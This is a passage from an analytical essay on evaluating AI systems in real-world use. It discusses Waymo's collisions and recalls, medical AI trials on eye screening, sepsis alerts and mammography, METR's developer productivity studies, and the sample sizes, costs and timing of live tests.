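### Collisions with pedestrians

None of the violations around school buses led to a reported collision, but a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a line of five vehicles waiting at a stop sign during the morning drop-off. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle, ran into the road between it and a large SUV, and crossed in front of the Waymo, which was coming the other way at 17 mph. The car braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

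It is too early to classify this case as a software fault, because the NTSB is still investigating the cause. The car was well under the 25 mph speed limit, but it was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, and NHTSA lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have gone slower. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 10 mph needs only about a third of the distance it needs at 17 mph. Investigators still have to work out when the girl became visible and how much time that left to react.

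After the collision, the Waymo stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco showed that a car's behavior after a collision needs its own test. Pulling over is normally good practice after a crash, but the Cruise car did it with a pedestrian trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet. A test that ended at impact would have missed this error.

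The Cruise crash also showed how much regulators depend on companies for information. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that doesn't know the car moved after the crash can't ask for a fix or check it. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision to NHTSA the same day.

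### Finding faults early, or testing on the public

On a favorable reading of the school bus and freeway cases, live monitoring worked. Waymo noticed the rise in school bus violations, found an interaction between two features that earlier tests had missed, and updated every affected car within two months of the first known event. A school district has no comparably quick way to correct thousands of human drivers. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo points out in its recall report that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing the buses.

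The other reading is that the cars were tested on children whose parents hadn't agreed to it. The first federal investigation began with a media report. Waymo kept driving at school times after the district asked it to stop, and the violations continued. Koopman notes that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the stops.

The lack of collisions is reassuring, but about two dozen violations is a small sample. If every violation carried the same chance of a collision, zero in 24 would be consistent with a chance as high as one in eight. The true chance is probably far lower than we can establish from the count alone, because most violations happen with no child in the car's path and the cars would try to avoid one.

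A reader of Koopman's article makes the best argument for letting the cars keep driving. If robotaxis prevent many deaths and injuries overall, it may be worth accepting that they do worse in a few rare situations. Waymo's crash record gives this argument some support, since keeping its cars off the road would leave more driving to people.

However, the Austin district asked for a pause of only a few hours a day. If that pause had moved 100,000 miles of driving from Waymo's cars to human drivers, there would have been about 0.28 more police-reportable crashes, at the crash rates in the IIHS study. That increase matters, but it is small enough to accept in order to keep cars with a known fault away from children getting on and off buses. A long pause across every city would lead to more additional crashes and might not be justified.

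The favorable reading therefore fits the first violations better than the later ones. Waymo's tests had missed an obscure conflict between two rules, and live use exposed it. The company then chose to keep sending its cars past school buses, relying on a fix that it had validated itself.

Waymo handled other faults more cautiously. When it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It also restricted freeway driving after the events in April and May. Its freeway experience shows that a pause does little good if it ends before anyone has confirmed that the repair works.

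### Evidence before the cars return

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV now wants Waymo to prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways without a driver. That proof would come before the public faces the risk again, whereas NHTSA's recall query into the school bus fix came almost a year after the cars had received it. But "reliably" has to be defined by a number, and the right number depends on how often the old software failed.

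The new software must at least pass reconstructions of the known failures, with different lights, traffic and layouts. Engineers can do most of this testing in simulation, then move to a closed course with real buses or cones. Waymo has been working with the Austin school district on tests with the district's buses. Each bus test should continue until the bus has folded in its stop arms, and should include remote staff whenever the car would normally contact them.

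The company would then have to count real encounters. The 3/*n* rule, applied earlier to AMIE's 100 chats, also gives how many failure-free encounters are needed to show an improvement with about 95% confidence.

| Failure rate of the old software | Clean encounters needed to show any improvement | Clean encounters needed to show a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
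| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

The encounters also have to be varied. Driving past the same parked bus 3,000 times would show little about a bus on another street in the rain. A period without incidents can mislead, too. The table shows that more than three months passed between Waymo's return to freeways on June 25 and the first incident in its November recall. Without knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered in that time, nobody can tell whether the repair had worked for a while or the cars had encountered few closures.

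Waymo could collect many of the encounters without putting anyone at extra risk. For the school bus fault, a specialist at the wheel could hold the car still while the software logged when it would have moved off, which would show whether it waits long enough. Potter reports that Waymo is already testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. A specialist can't easily reproduce many cars calling for help at once, so remote assistance would need a separate drill with a whole shift of staff.

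Someone outside the company should check the results. When Waymo announced its school bus recall, Ahmed Banafa, a technology analyst at San Jose State University, asked in ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* whether it would let a third party do this. Austin's bus cameras offer one way. If, for example, they recorded 20 violations and Waymo's own monitoring independently found 15 of them, the company would know that it was missing about a quarter. A regulator could then judge how far to trust Waymo's counts from cities without cameras.

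The company and the regulator also need to agree in advance on when to take the cars off the road again. Koopman suggests a system like the points on a human driver's license, in which repeated violations lead to a suspension or a ban from particular situations. The system would have to account for distance, because a fleet that drives two million miles a week will collect more violations than any one person. If a serious fault recurs even once after Waymo has declared it fixed, that might justify a pause while engineers find out why.

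The school bus fault came with a routine update to software that had previously handled the same situation, so a later update could bring it back even after the software passes a test for it. Waymo would need to repeat the rebuilt school bus and construction zone tests before every release, including releases that aren't meant to change how its cars handle either situation.

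## Do live results hold in other places, over time and with newer models?

A software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault, so a live test in July 2025 would have been a poor guide to what the cars did in September. Every live result has this weakness to some degree, because it comes from one place, one group of users and one version of the software.

If results change with the place and the model version, defenders of benchmarks can count that against live tests such as the Oxford and Kenyan trials, which are harder to rerun on newer models. Defenders of live tests conclude instead that researchers should repeat them, since a benchmark score is the same whichever clinic installs the model, so it can't show these differences.

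Both arguments depend on live results going out of date quickly. Researchers have since re-examined several well-known results, and some parts of them held up much better than others.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read the images. Google's AI system was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory and could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

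Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, visited 11 Thai clinics regularly over eight months to observe and interview nurses who used the system. The main problem they found was that the system often gave no reading. Its designers had set it to reject poor images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, so it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Clinics then told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

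Slow internet connections also slowed screening. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours. The team couldn't fix the connections, but it changed the procedure for rejected images. Eye specialists began reviewing these images alongside the patient's records before anyone had to travel, as Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

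The system's accuracy held up in Thailand. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system caught 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), while specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without such disease (their specificity). These figures do not show that patients were queuing from six in the morning.

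Google has since used the system on more than 600,000 patients in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites and had ophthalmologists grade them. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The system referred all 146 severe cases, though it underrated four of them. With only 146 cases, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%. The sample included only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which may have made the system look slightly better than it is.

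The system marked 20.9% of the Indian images as ungradable, about the same share as in Thailand, while ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% ungradable. It rejected images from patients over 60 most often, about a third of them. Technicians could take up to three photographs of each eye and then dilate the pupils, so the share of patients who needed a referral may have been lower than the share of images rejected. Still, the fault that Beede and colleagues described in 2020 also appeared in India, over several years of use.

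This is partly a choice, because Google set a strict standard for image quality to protect the system's accuracy, and a hospital could in principle relax it. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* now announces licenses of the system to partners in India and Thailand, who aim to deliver six million screenings over ten years.

### A sepsis alarm in different hospitals

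Epic, whose patient record software many US hospitals use, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic's fact sheet gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers in Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and measured 0.63, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, also reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

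Much of the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's came from how each side identified sepsis, rather than from the model performing worse in a new place. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical signs. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

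The timing of predictions mattered even more. A later study, summarized by 2 Minute Medicine, found an AUROC of 0.87 when it counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, for those made before the first sign of treatment. The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so to some extent it was detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection.

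Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. But a review of outside tests put the model's average AUROC at 0.65, TechTarget reported, close to Michigan's 0.63. Michigan's figure was therefore a better guide to what other hospitals would see than the company's fact sheet.

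Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It trained this version on a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

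| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, which this time was close to what outsiders found. This supports the case for better offline testing, since Epic's test became a much better guide after the company changed what it measured.

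The threshold is the part that transfers least well between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases, and the screen would not have shown why.

How useful an alert is also depends on how common sepsis is, even if the model is equally good everywhere. At MetroHealth, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 4% of encounters without sepsis. Because only 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis, four out of five alerts were false. At Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 3.8 true alerts (0.60 × 6.4) and 3.7 false ones (0.04 × 93.6) per 100 encounters, so about half its alerts would be correct.

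Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to check the model on their own patients, partly because the study leaves several questions unanswered. The model can't reliably score patients in their first hour without a blood count, and excluding patients for that reason removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so the alert itself could cause a patient to be counted as a correctly predicted case. The researchers did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

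The 2021 result is still relevant. In August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Some live tests have good results. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI rated each mammogram, assigned it to one reader or two, and marked suspicious areas. Earlier results showed that AI-supported screening reduced reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers, according to the oncology news site ecancer.

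More detected cancers could mean that the AI finds dangerous tumors earlier, or that it finds slow ones that would never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. These are cancers that screening missed or came too early to catch. HealthDay reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

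The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than two readers, and it did. News reports described the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.19 for the ratio, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of nearly a fifth.

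Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. The rise is encouraging but needs to be read with the same care. The trial calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, finding 29% more cancers at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Most of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if all the extra cancers had been harmless.

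Cutting mammogram reading by 44% while keeping the rate of interval cancers about level is still a very good result for a health service short of radiologists. The saving would vary by country, because much of it came from skipping the second reader. A US clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram could not save that work.

The trial also took nearly five years. Women entered it from April 2021 to December 2022, and the interval cancer results came out in January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. A clinic that buys a later version has to assume that the update did no harm. That assumption is plausible for software that does one narrow task, but it failed for Waymo's cars around school buses.

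Repeating MASAI for each version and region would be impractical, but some differences between sites show up quickly. Google tested a different breast screening system in silent mode at 12 sites in London. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes how researchers monitored the share of women the system would have recalled for more tests and adjusted its threshold to suit the local service. They could do this without waiting two years for data on interval cancers.

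### Doctors who get used to the AI

The people using a system can change even if the software and the building stay the same. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a change at four centers in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the AI highlights possible ones on the video. The centers introduced the AI at the end of 2021 but kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

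In the three months before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who had become used to the AI's help searched less well without it.

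The figures fit that explanation, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate it from other changes over the same months. The patients may have been different. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the earlier 28.4%. If lost skill alone explained the lower rates, the AI must have made up for only half of the loss. It seems at least as likely that busier schedules or lower-risk patients lowered both rates, in which case part of the 6-point drop had nothing to do with skill.

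A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use the AI and others to work without it, then have both groups work unaided at intervals. It would also need to run much longer than three months, because nobody knows whether such an effect grows, levels off or disappears once doctors notice it.

If the effect is real, it also complicates later trials. If a trial compared doctors using AI with colleagues who had come to depend on it but had to work without it, the AI would look more helpful than if those colleagues had never used it.

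### Software developers with and without AI

The clearest case of a result going out of date comes from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

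The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. Before starting, they had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. At those rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning had also expected large savings.

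The design avoids a common problem in studies of programming. Developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so the AI couldn't inflate the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. But the developers knew their own large, demanding projects extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute than it might have on an unfamiliar one. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't apply to software work in general, and that newer models might speed up even these developers. (Plenty of people quoted the 19% without either warning.)

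METR began a second study with newer tools in August 2025. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom were in the first study. The results are in METR (2026).

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
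| Second study, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither new estimate clearly differs from no effect. METR considers them very weak evidence of how much AI was helping by then, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were keeping tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

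Suppose a developer has five tasks that take four hours each without AI and two with it, and five that take two hours each either way. AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 20, a saving of 33%. If the developer keeps four of the tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the study would measure a cut from 14 hours to 12, or 14%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this because the developer withholds the tasks before they are assigned.

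METR therefore thinks the real saving was probably larger than its estimates. But developers who ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If they left out the waiting time, the estimates would overstate the saving.

Even so, the 19% slowdown no longer fairly describes experienced developers using AI. In about a year, the returning developers went from clearly slower with AI to probably faster, despite a method that tended to understate the benefit. METR's new estimate covers tools from late 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

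METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't withhold. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, but that would drive away even more of the people who refuse to work without it. Studies in medicine may have the same problem if clinicians become as unwilling to work without their AI tools.

### What lasts and what expires

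Figures for how well people do with a particular model seem to go out of date first, at least for general-purpose models that developers replace every few months. METR's figures stayed current for about a year. Figures for software that stays in use unchanged remain relevant for longer, so a 2021 study of Epic's first sepsis model still matters to the hospitals that run it.

Faults that come from where a system is used last longer. A better model doesn't improve a clinic's lighting or speed up its internet connection. Google's eye-screening system was still rejecting a fifth of images years after researchers first reported the problem. But such faults can go away quickly if somebody buys a lamp or changes a setting, so a clinic should check for them before assuming an old report applies.

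Users' overestimates of how much AI helps them may last even longer. The developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed, and the Nigerian health workers overrated the model's help with their patients. Those studies used older models, but a newer model doesn't make it easier to know how a task would have gone without it. A user who now reports a large benefit could well be right, but the report alone is weak evidence.

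The reasons behind a result are usually more useful to people elsewhere than its numbers. For example, any alarm that uses a doctor's treatment decisions as an input can look better than it is, whatever the disease or the quality of the model. A hospital can therefore ask its supplier how accurate the alarm's alerts were before treatment began, then run the alarm in silent mode to set its own threshold.

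Defenders of benchmarks therefore have a good point about scores, but a much weaker one about everything else. Old live results are a poor way to choose between current models, but they are often the best available list of what to check when a clinic adopts one.

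## What does live evaluation cost, and when is it worth it?

A live test can be repeated for every new model or clinic only if someone can afford it. Running the AI is usually a small part of the cost. Most of the cost comes from the number of people or miles needed to measure a small difference. Researchers can calculate that number before the test begins.

### How many patients a trial needs

Researchers planning a trial first choose the smallest effect they want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. For two equal groups with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard formula for the number of patients in each group is:

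*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The difference between the rates is squared, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

Suppose an AI tool reduces treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. The term in square brackets is about 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 10,800 patients. The Kenyan trial, which found no significant difference in treatment failure, had about 4,700. Death and hospital admission are rarer, so detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, also a reduction of a quarter, would take about 55,000 patients per group.

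The formula treats patients as independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have slightly similar results. A clinician's hundredth patient therefore adds less information than the first patient of a new clinician. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their results. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. They also expected to lose 10% of patients before the study ended.

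| Fall in event rate | Patients per group, if independent | Patients per group, grouped by clinician | Total to enroll, allowing for 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 36,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 82,000 | 182,000 |

The first row shows the effect the Kenyan trial aimed to detect, with a target of 9,000 patients. The last row is consistent with the researchers' estimate that detecting a modest effect on death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients. To enroll 182,000 patients in the same 12 weeks, they would have needed about 300 clinics like Penda's instead of 16. PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, paid two academics to calculate how large an expansion would have to be. The organizers then decided not to extend the trial, partly because of the resources it would take.

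The researchers would have had to recruit more clinicians, because running the trial for longer at the same clinics wouldn't have been enough. With a correlation of 0.006, 52 clinicians can never provide more information than about 9,000 independent patients would, however many people they see, and the trial needed the equivalent of 10,800.

Enrolling sicker patients reduces the number of patients needed much more. If treatment fails for 20% of patients without AI and 15% with it, the formula gives about 900 patients per group. The result would then apply only to high-risk patients, but they are often the ones for whom a better decision matters most.

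### How many miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Their baseline was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)^*n*. A fleet as deadly as human drivers could avoid a death by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make that unlikely. With *F* at the human rate, setting that chance to 5% gives *n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*), or about 275 million miles. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for AMIE's chats is a shortcut for the same calculation.

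If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, over which human drivers would have only a 5% chance of one death or none. The right baseline is also open to question. Kalra and Paddock used a national average, whereas the IIHS study's figures imply about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers in Waymo's cities.

| Deaths or fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 per 100 million |
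|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 216 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, up from 220.6 million three months earlier, so it probably passed 275 million in July. But the first row may not apply, because Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists a fatal collision involving a driverless car in January 2025. If crashes count regardless of fault, Waymo's June total would meet the local standard with one fatal crash but not with two. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

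A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail the zero-death test. Cars that were 20% less deadly than human drivers would complete 275 million miles without a death only about 9% of the time, and cars that were 80% less deadly only 55% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% improvement would require more than 11 billion miles. At its recent pace, Waymo would take about 55 years to drive that far.

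"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that companies could not prove a low death rate by test-driving before release. Google's fleet then had 55 cars, and even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles needed. Waymo has since driven about that far, but mostly while carrying the public, which supports the report's conclusion.

The calculation also assumes that the risk per mile stays constant. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that software updates and changing surroundings can change that risk. Waymo combines the miles driven by different software versions because each version alone would have too few. If one version had driven 51 million miles, about three months of Waymo's driving, without a death, that would have shown only that its death rate was below about 5.9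 per 100 million miles, a limit more than five times the human average.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that Kalra and Paddock's approach ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. No company would put a car on the road without other evidence that it was safe, and safe miles add to that evidence. This reasoning is more realistic, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. How confident anyone should be after those miles still depends heavily on how confident they were before, so a company and a skeptical regulator could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same driving record.

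### What the money and staff time buy

The model's advice cost 4 cents per patient, or about $190 for everyone in the Kenyan trial's AI group. Finding out whether the advice helped took far more work. The team screened 17,626 patients and included 9,347 in the analysis. Research assistants obtained written consent before each visit and had two follow-up calls to make for each patient, or more than 19,000 in all. Six family physicians did all the expert reviews.

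Research plans are also hard to follow exactly in a working clinic. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 876 protocol deviations. In 570, the patient saw a clinician who had not consented to take part, and in the other 306, more than one clinician treated the patient. A setup error in the record system also gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it.

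The Oxford study was much cheaper because nobody had to find or follow real patients. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. A technical fault stopped two of the chatbots from replying, so the team had to pay and replace 98 people. It replaced another 13 because a software error had put them in more than one group, and it excluded 493 who started but didn't finish. The £2,900 doesn't include the work of the researchers and the seven doctors who prepared the cases and answer key, which was probably worth far more.

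Agweyu and colleagues name the Gates Foundation as the trial's funder but don't give a budget. Grants for similar work suggest the scale:

- Gates Foundation's *Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne* (2024) records $6,133,140 over 35 months to evaluate language models that support clinical decisions in five African countries, or about $1.2 million per country.
- Gates Foundation's *eHealth Africa* (2024) records $220,123 over nine months for evidence on the feasibility and impact of such a model in Nigerian primary care.
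- ICTworks describes a $60 million program, backed by the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, to evaluate AI tools that frontline health workers already use. Awards go up to $1 million or $3 million, depending on the type of project, according to the listing site Granted AI.

Safety drivers' wages give a rough idea of what it costs to test robotaxis on the road. Driving 275 million miles at 25 mph takes 11 million hours. If a safety driver costs $30 an hour, the wages come to $330 million, not including the cars. Once the driver is gone, the company no longer pays those wages, and passengers' fares help pay for the miles. A company therefore has a strong financial reason to collect its evidence after release.

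### Results that arrive after the model has changed

Both medical studies collected their data quickly. Analysis, writing and peer review took much longer.

| Stage | Oxford study | Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting participants and collecting data | 8 weeks, to October 14, 2024 | 12 weeks, to July 16, 2025 |
| From then until the journal received the paper | 29 weeks | 22 weeks |
| From receipt to acceptance | 24 weeks | 24 weeks |

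The Oxford results appeared in February 2026, about 16 months after the last participant finished. If a developer replaces its model every six months, results published after such a delay describe a model two or three versions old. The journal accepted the Kenyan paper in June 2026, almost 15 months after PATH (2025) announced the trial. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better.

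Recruiting patients faster would therefore save little time. Researchers could save more by releasing results before peer review, as the team behind Penda's earlier study did about three months after the last visit it covered. Results released this way have had less scrutiny. The team that retested the ChatGPT Health cases, for example, had to withdraw a claim from an early version of its paper. For a model already in wide use, an early result that might need correcting is probably still more useful than a peer-reviewed one about a retired model.

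### Who takes the risk, and who pays

Patients in the Kenyan trial gave written consent after learning that their clinician might use AI, and guardians consented for children. Only 322 of the 10,913 eligible patients refused. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The trial left out emergencies and people who lacked the mental capacity to consent, so it can't show how the tool affects some of the patients at greatest risk.

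Other road users have no such choice. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and injured someone or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, so comparing Waymos with human drivers over the same miles is again the fairer way to measure risk to bystanders.

At the 2013 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet twice as deadly would cause about six. If regulators relied on deaths alone to detect the problem, about three extra people would die before the fleet had driven enough miles to judge. That is a good reason to also track less serious crashes and near misses, which give an earlier warning.

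Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot programs in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability. This could make it easier for an injured person to get compensation, though it wouldn't give them a choice about taking the risk.

In medicine, the people who profit from a model often don't pay for its trial. A charity funded the Kenyan trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Independent funding makes the result more credible, but it also gives the developer free evidence about its product. A shared testing service like the one Schwartz and Waters propose would spread the cost more widely.

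### What it costs to wait

Testing can also do harm by delaying something useful. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. If that is right, taking the whole fleet off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more such crashes.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues make a similar point about airbags in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. Airbag deployments caused an estimated 320 deaths up to the start of 2009, while frontal airbags saved an estimated 50,457 lives from 1975 to 2017. The two estimates cover different periods, but the benefit was clearly far larger than the harm. Scanlon and colleagues all work for Waymo, which gains from a faster release, and they chose a technology that turned out well. Their example also supports careful monitoring,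 because manufacturers redesigned airbags after early ones injured some people.

Waymo also cites a RAND study that compared releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years until they were much safer. In the model, releasing them earlier prevented more harm. But this argument depends on the cars already being at least slightly safer, which a regulator needs evidence to establish.

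A hypothetical example shows when testing first is worth the delay. A network of clinics sees 100,000 patients a month and is considering an AI tool. There is an 80% chance that the tool prevents 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and a 20% chance that it causes 10 more per 1,000. Using the tool without testing it would prevent an average of 200 failures a month (0.8 × 500 − 0.2 × 1,000). If a six-month trial correctly showed whether the tool helps, the network would then use it only if it did, which would prevent an average of 400 failures a month (0.8 × 500).

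| Policy | Failures prevented if the tool lasts 9 months | Failures prevented if it lasts 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once without monitoring | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Test for six months first | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| Release at once and withdraw after three months if harmful | 3,000 | 9,000 |

Testing first is better than an unmonitored release only if the tool would otherwise have been in use for more than a year. So a trial of a model that its developer will soon replace may not be worth the wait, unless the result also applies to later versions.

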